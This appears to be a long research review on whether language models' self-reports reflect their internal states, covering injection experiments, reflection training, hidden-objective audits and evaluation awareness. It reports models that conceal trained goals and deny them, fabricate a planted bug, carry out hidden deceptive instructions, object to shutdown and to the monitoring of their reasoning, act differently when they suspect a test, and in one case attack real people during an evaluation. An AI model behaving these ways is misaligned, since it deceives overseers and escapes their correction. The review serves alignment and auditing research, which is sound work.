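Even the remainder's 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers held activity along the relevant J-lens vectors at its original level in every layer, swapping the remainder had no effect. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. In the injection test, the same control reduced the remainder's effect nearly to zero.

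The obvious objection is that the lens selects directions by their effect on words, so their link to reports is built in. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also describe reportability as "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired Gurnee and colleagues' work. According to that theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

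The objection largely explains the 88%, since the researchers chose the vector for "Rugby" because such vectors make the model say the word. It also makes the 5% less surprising, because the remainder excludes directions that tend to affect words, so its average effect on them should be small. But a small average can hide strong effects in particular situations, and another route might well have appeared when someone asked the model about its thoughts. In these tests, hardly any effect came by another route. The definition also doesn't settle *when* the model will say a word, and the injected "lightning" appeared only where the reply called for it.

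Another experiment depended less on the lens's readings. Gurnee and colleagues used the network's weights to find attention heads that are especially good at passing J-lens vectors from one position to another. When they switched off the top 1% of heads in the layers where the J-space is active, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 0.54 to 0.09. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the reports.

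These results are mainly about naming a thought. In the injection tests that began with a supplied claim that the model had detected a thought, the model didn't have to decide whether there was anything to report, which is the step the gates affect. The results also come mostly from Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of them on an open model. His replication was for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

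### Which states have a path into words

Researchers can now trace at least part of the path from state to report for an injected concept, the position of an injection, and some preferences learned in training. They can also trace the last part of that path for a concept that has a one-word name and is active in the J-space, which also contributes to silent reasoning. But much of what guides a model's writing takes a different path.

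Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The network evidently represented the language in more than one way, since the answer depended on the J-space and the continuation depended on something else. A report can therefore be causally connected to a real internal state and still be wrong about the state that controls the behaviour.

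Sometimes information is absent from the J-space until somebody asks for it. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke lines. So asking a question can create the path that the answer uses, though nobody knows what moves the information into the J-space.

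The method a network uses for a calculation may have no path into its reports. Dehaene and Naccache compare Claude's mistaken account of how it adds with the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had not in fact chosen. They suggest that the J-space has similarly limited access to what happens outside it, but say the evidence is still thin. The result of a sum can clearly reach the J-space, but nobody has found a path that could carry the two parallel estimates behind 36 + 59 into an explanation as the method used.

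Reports of reasons are even harder to trace. The lens gives a list of separate words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but doesn't show how they are related. The model may represent the relation in a form that the lens can't read, but no experiment has traced a path from an internal representation of what caused an answer to a sentence that states the cause.

The evidence is also weak for reports of experience. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space contents in Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models, the models described their own stream of consciousness in a flatter, more mechanical way. But the same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to help produce experiential language about anyone, so its role in these reports doesn't show that they describe the model's own experience.

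One experiment may have found a model representing a state as its own, which Lindsey's metacognitive criterion requires. Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. These words look like a reaction to a failure that was not visible in the text, but the researchers have not shown that the failure caused them, and the instruction alone might have done so.

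## Does a model's self-description also shape what it does?

Smith and Maes required causal connection to run both ways, so that changing a program's description of itself would also change the program. Most of the experiments on language models test whether a model's internal state affects its description of itself. To test the reverse, a researcher has to change the description and look for a matching change in the model's activations or behaviour.

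### Thinking about aquariums on request

Lindsey tried a simple version of this. A prompt asked the model to write out a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while doing so. Another version told the model not to think about the word. Lindsey then compared the activations over the copied sentence with the concept vector for the word, using the cosine of the angle between them:

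$$\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Vectors for other words supplied a baseline.

When told to think about the word, every model represented it above the baseline and more strongly than when told not to. Most models stayed above the baseline even when told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the signal faded out by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. In the Claude 3 models, the signal was still present at the last layer, as if they were about to output the word.

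The promise "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as a direct instruction. Lindsey also tried remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" to check whether positive or negative wording alone was enough. The difference between the positive and negative remarks was much smaller or absent, so the instruction or incentive itself mattered.

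Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspection and probably relies on much the same machinery as talking about a concept on request. An instruction from a user is also not a self-description. The experiment does show that words about a model's state can change that state, which must be possible for a model's self-descriptions to have the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, and words such as "imagine" and "thoughts" also appeared. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers,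 though neither task affected the copied sentence.

It is less clear how much of this is control. Mentioning a concept somewhere in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as a bare mention did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out much more effectively. Maes's definition requires a *corresponding* effect, and "don't think about oranges" has roughly the opposite effect. If a model's own words work the same way, writing "I'm not thinking about oranges" could help make that statement false by putting oranges in the J-space.

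A description can also change what the model is ready to say while barely changing how it represents the text. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens by several standard deviations. They also measured whether the network was processing Python, using the activations with the J-space part removed, and the instruction moved this measure by no more than about one standard deviation. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same pattern. Text that really had the property in question moved the measure by three to six standard deviations.

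### Reasoning with words the model could say

If the J-space held nothing but labels for use in reports, editing it would not affect how a model solves problems. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to arrive at "spider", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. They then exchanged it for "ant":

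$$\mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V\big(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts $\mathbf{c}$ of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation $\mathbf{h}$. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts, and the rest of the activation is left unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

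On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that later layers used the animal to work out the number of legs. If the "spider" vector contained a bit of "8" and the swap had changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

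The researchers also built vectors for the middle steps without using the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its original level. So the J-space part, though small, accounts for most of a concept's effect on this kind of reasoning, as it does for reports.

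One example comes closer to a self-description. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and replacing either one with the other reversed the model's choice. The model would presumably have used these words if asked for its plan.

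Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, sparing any word the model was likely to output next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The effects on other tasks varied:

| Little or no effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed |
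|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating and summarising |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Writing sonnets |

Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written steps apparently store some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

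These experiments show that reports and some silent reasoning draw on the same representations. They don't show a report causing behaviour, since the model made no report. Because the representations are shared, the J-space is more like the download program's live variable than its log, at least for strongly active concepts. When the researchers swapped concepts, such as "China" for "France", across sixteen types of question, the model gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

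### Training a reflection that nobody asks for

If silent reasoning uses representations of what a model might say, then changing what it *would* say in some situation should change what it does there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with *counterfactual reflection training*, which they applied to Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 task prompts from the environments Anthropic uses for training, had the model start on the tasks, and cut each attempt off at a random turn. In some attempts the model had already done something undesirable, and in others it was in a position to.
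2. At the cut they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs, applying the relevant ones to the task in its own words.
4. They deleted the principles, leaving the unfinished task, the question and the reflection.
5. They trained the model on these examples, adjusting its weights only to make the reflection more probable. The training never rewarded or demonstrated a better way of finishing the task.

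They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first test had 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one in the code, and then had to report its progress. The second had 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as one in which a legal assistant must exaggerate risks to inflate the client's bill. Another model graded the responses from 0 to 1. In the first test, 0 meant openly admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In the second, 0 meant refusing the hidden instruction and telling the user about it, and 1 meant carrying it out.

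The trained model was much more honest on both tests. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had also become more active in its J-space while it read the test prompts, before it wrote anything. To see whether they were responsible for the improvement, the researchers removed the vectors for the words about ethics and reflection that had increased most, 176 of them for the first test and 63 for the second. They did the same to the original model as a control:

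| Dishonesty score | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on these words. On the second, removing the words raised the trained model's score by 0.18, more than half of its gain, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement may depend on J-space words outside their list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

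A useful control would be to train a model on the same reflections attached to the wrong tasks. If it improved as much, the gain would come from reading a lot about honesty and not from what the model would say in that particular situation. Even without that control, the result is some of the best evidence that a model's readiness to describe its situation in certain terms can change how it behaves.

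### Text about AI systems, before and after training

In reflection training, a model's descriptions of itself affect its behaviour by changing its weights. After training, the reflections themselves have no further influence, just as the download program's settings file has none once the program has started. With a run-time link, a description would change the model's behaviour in the same conversation, with the weights fixed.

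The training route doesn't need text about the particular model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, and varied only what they read about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more got web text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved either badly or well. The test put each model in the position of an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

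| What the model read about AI | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters more, because the synthetic documents nearly gave away the answers to the scenarios on the left. Only the effect of the good examples carried over to new scenarios. All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, though adding such examples later in training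 had lasting bad effects.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were too small to carry out long tasks. The models chose between two written options, which is close to predicting what an AI would do. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions of AI systems in general change what a model expects of an AI assistant, and that the model applies this expectation when a prompt puts it in that role. It doesn't show whether a large model acting over many steps would follow the same expectation.

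In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings while still identifying as an AI. The trained model then expressed preferences that were not in those examples. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objections to people monitoring its reasoning, and a desire for lasting memory and more independence. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI models, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It remained helpful and acted on these preferences only when invited to. Two open models shifted in the same directions, but less.

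The researchers also used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1, with its weights unchanged, to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally shifted in the same direction as after the training, but much further. Here the self-description is linked to the preferences at run time, because removing the prompt would remove the description. The result also makes it more plausible that the trained model had learned to play a conscious AI, a possibility the researchers raise. Most of their tests recorded what the models said they preferred, and there is less evidence about what the models did.

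The study takes no position on whether GPT-4.1 is conscious. The model changed because it had learned to claim that it is, and a false claim could presumably have changed it just as much.

### True because the speaker adopted it

A self-description that shapes behaviour can become true even if it wasn't based on observing an internal state. Some philosophers think that much of what people say about themselves works like this. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that your answer, which he calls an *avowal*, expresses a judgement you are making and are committed to, rather than reporting something you found by looking inward.

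Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. The gambler can treat the resolution as a psychological fact and estimate from past experience how long it will last. But the resolution was not meant as a forecast, and it binds the gambler only while the gambler still endorses it. Victoria McGeer puts more weight on what people do after they say what they want or intend. They adjust their conduct to match, partly because other people hold them to it. On this view, we can rely on what people say about themselves largely because they work to make it true.

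When a model says it will admit any failure to find a bug, that statement might be reliable for a similar reason. Haiku 4.5 learned to say honest things about situations like that one, and its conduct then moved towards what it would have said. The comparison with a person is loose, though, because Haiku wrote its reflections from principles that Anthropic supplied, and the training process changed its conduct. The experiment doesn't show that the model noticed a gap between its words and its conduct and closed it.

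The usual test for grounding could misjudge a self-description that shapes behaviour. Even an ungrounded description might predict behaviour well if the model tends to act in line with what it has said about itself. To test for this, a researcher would need to change the description and see whether the behaviour changes to match, then check whether it still does when the task rewards different behaviour.

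What a model writes about itself affects its later words only while the text, or the cached activations from it, remains available to the network. A person can usually remember a promise days later, but a commitment a model makes in one conversation has no effect on the next unless somebody carries the text over or uses it for training.

Adopting a self-description also can't make a false account of the past true. If a model wrongly says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it might conceivably use that method on the next sum as a result, but its account of how it got 95 would still be wrong.

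## Can a model report its own goals?

When a researcher injects the concept "bread" into a network, the model's report can depend on a vector at a known layer. A goal may have no such vector. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings that weren't in its training. This definition doesn't require the network to represent the objective anywhere.

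A model's goal can be a disposition spread through its weights. Suppose training has given a model the habit of putting chocolate into recipes. The habit affects the model's activations when someone asks for a recipe, but when someone asks "What are your goals?", the activations may contain nothing about chocolate. To answer correctly, the model would have to work out what it does in typical cases, or have learned a description of the habit along with the habit itself.

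To study whether a model can report its own goals, researchers usually train it on examples that show a habit but never describe it, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation.

### Habits that nobody described

Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to prefer, say, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, using examples that labelled neither option as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, which raised the worry about causal bypassing.

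Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with open models and two further habits from the original study. One was writing insecure code. The other was a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The table gives the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained habit:

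| Habit | Example question | All layers trained | One layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | The same | 68% | 56% |

The last column comes from the smallest version of a common training method called LoRA, which freezes a layer's weights $W$ and trains a small addition to them. In this version, the layer turns its input $\mathbf{x}$ into

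$$\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and training adjusts only the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Whatever the input, the addition is some multiple of $\mathbf{b}$, so the training can do little more than learn a steering vector and when to apply it. Even the "when" turned out to matter little. Fixed vectors did about as well, with scores of 100% for risk, 76 to 87% for insecure code and 53 to 66% for the secret words.

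A model can answer these questions correctly without any information about how it chooses. Many of them ask for a single word, and a general push towards the concept of risk will tend to make a network pick "risk" over "safety". Each vector was also specific to the habit it came from. With a vector from the risk training, only 18 to 22% of answers about code counted as self-aware, and the code vectors did even worse on questions about risk. So the training had not activated a general ability to describe oneself.

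### One vector behind the choice and the answer

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside Gemma 3 12B for the cause of the risk result. They trained a larger LoRA addition on one layer, so it could add different vectors to different inputs, and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line.

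They then trained a single vector from scratch, using only the risky choices. Adding it just before the model's answer made the model choose the gambles and describe itself as risk-seeking. For a model trained to make safe choices, the logit lens mapped the learned vector to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in several other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represented such concepts and used them for many purposes, and that training selected the relevant one and amplified it.

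This fits a common cause, with the vector pushing the choice towards the gamble and separately pushing the answer towards the word "risk". It also fits the model reading its own disposition. If the raised level of "risk" *is* the disposition, then an answer that depends on the vector depends on the disposition, and removing the vector would remove both. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could change the model's choices in some other way and check whether its self-description changes to match.

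Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did something close to this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured behaviour with two gambling games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon, earning more with each step but risking a loss. They measured self-report with a personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities. They then steered the models with vectors from different sources and counted an effect only if it was far larger than random vectors produced:

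| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people, or general personality profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in the games | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. Removing those cues left 32% of the effect. Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, giving them opposite signs. In 69 to 89% of these combinations, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

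This looks incompatible with Wang's result, where one vector did both. The results may differ because the habit here was narrower. A vector made from choices in one of the games kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it probably captured something like "turn over more cards" rather than a taste for risk. Wang's training covered a variety of scenarios, and the right answers had risk in common. If this explanation is correct, a model may be able to describe a broad habit accurately but not a narrow one.

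Conditional habits are even harder for models to report. Betley and colleagues had also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then asked them whether their behaviour depended on a trigger. When Wang and colleagues repeated this, Gemma learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but its answers about the trigger were less accurate than the untrained model's. An auditor would very much want to know about a goal that a model pursues only under special conditions, and this model couldn't report one even though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

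### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for answers that a push towards one concept could not produce. They devised the experiment with fictitious characters and ran it on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* later ran it on open models. One character, Macbeth, chooses between flats according to five random weights, so he is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices for each of the 100 characters.

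The researchers inferred the learned weights from 5,000 new choices and compared them with the weights the models stated:

| Correlation between stated and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that background knowledge barely helped. The second result is impressive because the models had to produce 500 numbers that appeared nowhere in their training text. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variance, so any single stated weight could be far off. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues put the best result for people reporting their own weights at about 0.80.

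The further training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This result would matter most in practice, but it is weaker evidence of introspection because the weights were not random. A model presumably uses common sense to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and common sense would also help it guess the weights. The training may partly have taught the models how to express such guesses as numbers.

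Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models introspect, so a common cause remains possible here too. A network could also store Macbeth's preferences much as it stores other facts about him, then use them both to choose for him and to describe him. That would be a real connection between choice and report, but it would not show that the network can describe a goal of its own that it has never stored as a fact about anyone.

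Repeating the experiment on other models showed that the ability is fragile. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. All of them learned to choose well, but when the researchers trained every layer, only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on, with clearly negative correlations, and the researchers can't explain why. Similarly, only the larger of the two Gemma 4 models they tried reported its preferences well.

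The study also tested more directly whether accurate reporters choose and report with much the same components. The researchers ranked the newly trained components by their importance for choosing, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the training's effect on reporting this restored. They also ran the reverse test, ranking components by their importance for reporting and measuring the effect on choosing. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect, which supports a real connection between choice and report.

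### Access and honesty

None of these models had been trained to conceal anything, so poor access to their own goals could explain a wrong answer. Outside such experiments, a model may misreport a goal even though its network represents that goal accurately.

Call an answer *candid* if it matches whatever the model's self-model contains. This doesn't require the model to have intentions about honesty. Candour and causal connection can then vary independently:

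| | Candid answer | Answer that isn't candid |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model connected to the goal | States the goal, and would state a different one if the goal changed | Denies the goal or names another, although the network represents it |
| Self-model not connected to the goal | Repeats a learned description, which may be true or false | Hides or alters a description that never depended on the goal |

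A model with the chocolate habit might write "I just try to give people good recipes". If the model represents the habit, it could write this because training has penalised admitting it. If it has no access to the habit, it could write the same sentence because assistants usually describe themselves that way. Rewarding the model for admitting misbehaviour might help in the first case. In the second, the model has no knowledge of the habit to report, and searching its internals for a concealed self-description will find nothing, even though the habit is real.

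Some disappointing answers result from how the question is worded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about prohibited actions they had taken in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. They sometimes acknowledged actions that AISI counts as cheating but presented them as permitted. Such a model might candidly report what it did and still answer "no" when asked if it cheats.

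### Models trained to keep an objective hidden

To practise finding concealed goals, researchers build models that have them. The Claude variant that exploits the biases of reward models, mentioned at the start as a case for self-reports, is the best-studied example. Marks and colleagues made it from Claude 3.5 Haiku in stages:

1. They continued its pretraining on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models wrongly favour 52 kinds of behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong.
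2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, first with examples and then with rewards.
3. They tested it on the other five, and on new biases that it read about only in the prompt. It exploited these more often than before as well, so it had learned something more general than 47 habits.

At this point the model sometimes admitted the objective when asked to explain its behaviour. The researchers wanted a harder case, so they added documents claiming that reward models severely penalize such admissions, and trained the model to resist prompts designed to extract the objective. The model then generally hid the objective while still pursuing it.

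The model's answer had changed although its objective had not, which suggests that it had become less candid. But its earlier admissions are weaker evidence than they seem that it had access to its objective. The model had read documents describing these biases, so it could have used them to explain an odd recipe, as an outsider who had read them could, without consulting its own objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to it and failed, identifying less than 15% of the behaviours in more than 70 hours of work. When that team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, however, it gave itself 8.5 on average. The model would also describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if asked about the study by name, but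 the fourth team never learned that the study existed.

One of the successful teams prefilled the model's reply with the start of a private note, "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Several mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. Another team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features. When the model processed a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors", a feature for reward-model biases became active. A single researcher used this lead to find the documents in 90 minutes.

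These findings suggest that the network linked its assistant character to the biases while the model avoided admitting to them. They don't establish that it represented the biases as its own goal. When a model continues a planted note, it is partly writing fiction that the researcher began. The feature was useful mainly because it pointed to incriminating training data, and Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning would have found the same documents. If a goal arose from rewards alone, there might be no such documents to find.

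*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to two misaligned models. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to satisfy biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. Since the lens picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, these results fit better with the models withholding their goals than with their lacking access to them. But single words don't show who is tricking whom or why, and "trick" could describe the code in front of the model.

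Researchers now routinely run tests on models with concealed habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open version of the reward-model case. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't confess when directly asked, which shows that denial is easy to train for a wide range of goals. The researchers used several methods to train the models not to confess, so the result doesn't show how often a model would come to hide a goal by itself.

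### Answers from a model that suspects a test

Models will mostly be asked directly about hidden goals in evaluations, and recent models often recognise evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering that possibility is less than believing it, and a model that notices a test could still behave exactly as it would otherwise, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do.

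There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator reviewed transcripts using interpretability tools. The tools' readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

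*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Gurnee and colleagues instead removed representations inside the network, such as "fake" and "fictional", that marked a situation as a test. This sometimes brought out malicious tendencies that the model had not shown before.

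None of these experiments asked about goals, but an example with invented numbers shows what suspicion could do to the answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If it has one, it admits it 60% of the time when it suspects nothing and 5% of the time when it suspects a test. A model without such a goal always denies having one. If the model suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the chance that it admits a real goal is

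$$0.96 \times 0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.60 = 0.072$$

A denial then lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.928}{0.10 \times 0.928 + 0.90} \approx 9.3\%$$

If the model never suspected a test, the same denial would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 4.3%. If it suspects a test nearly every time, asking a thousand times wouldn't help much, because the answers would mostly show what it writes when it suspects a test. An admission would still be strong evidence in this example, since a model with nothing to hide never makes one. An admission from a real model may be weaker evidence, because a model that thinks the conversation is a test or a game may play along and admit to a goal it doesn't have.

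A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make what it says when asked differ from what it does when nobody has asked it anything. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Someone relying on those answers would have wrongly expected it not to attack.

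## Can training make self-reports more trustworthy?

Developers can try to train a model to give more reliable self-reports, but they can only reward what a grader can check. The model may satisfy the grader by learning a better description of itself, without its reports becoming more causally connected to its internal states.

Suppose a developer looks up the essay-marking model's internal state after each essay and rewards the model whenever it reports its own strictness correctly. A model that bases its report on the note about the writer is rewarded on 90.5% of essays, while one that reads its own state is rewarded on only 85%. Training would therefore favour the model whose reports are disconnected from its state, even though every label was right.

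If the developer sets the state by a coin flip during training, the model earns more reward by reading the state than by relying on the note. The outcome of training therefore depends a good deal on whether the examples include states that can't be inferred from the text.

### Training on planted thoughts

Concept injection supplies such examples, because the text stays the same whatever the researcher injects. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) used it to train the open model DeepSeek-7B. In half of the training examples, he added the vector for one of 40 concepts at layer 20, only at the last token of the prompt, and trained the model to write "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. The other half had no injection, and the correct reply was a denial. Theoinjection strength and the wording of the question varied.

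The injection was applied to only one token, so it was no longer acting on the network when the network named the concept a few words into its reply. Information about the concept had to reach that point through the cache.

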